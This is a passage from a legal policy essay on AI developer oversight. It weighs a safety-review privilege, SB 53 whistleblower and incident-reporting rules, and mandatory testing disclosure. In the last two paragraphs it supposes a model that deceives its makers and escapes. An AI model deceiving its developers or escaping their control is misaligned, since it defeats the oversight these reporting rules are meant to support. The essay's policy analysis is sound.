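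A broad privilege, however, would hide the documents on which good oversight claims depend. The shareholders of Clovis and Walmart survived motions to dismiss because they could quote what the directors had read. Under a broad privilege, companies would label evidence of danger as a safety review to keep it secret. The hospital law avoids some of this by leaving patients' ordinary medical records unprotected. An AI version could protect engineers' opinions about what went wrong while leaving test results, and anything sent to the board, open to inspection. Lawyers would dispute where to draw the line between the two, but that seems better than having engineers withhold frank opinions.

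Whistleblower protection makes it harder for companies to keep employees quiet. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or deal with serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This second requirement is very valuable for an oversight claim, because the people who would be sued for ignoring warnings receive specific ones. But an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has less protection, and a company afraid of leaks may let fewer people see the test results.

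If the law requires a developer to report that a model deceived its makers and escaped, a general counsel can no longer advise the company to say nothing. SB 53 already requires reports of the most serious incidents and exempts them from California's public records law, so companies can be frank with the state without publishing the details. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to people who aren't shareholders, including workers whose skills fade because they rely on AI.

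The problem Arlen identified applies to any duty to report, because a company has to report only what it finds. A developer could comply by testing less, or by classifying each escape as just below the reporting threshold. Reporting rules therefore work best when the company must also run particular tests and an outsider can check that it ran them. Mandatory reporting on those terms is the most promising of the four proposals, because it ensures that test results are recorded and leaves executives free to speak publicly about catastrophe.
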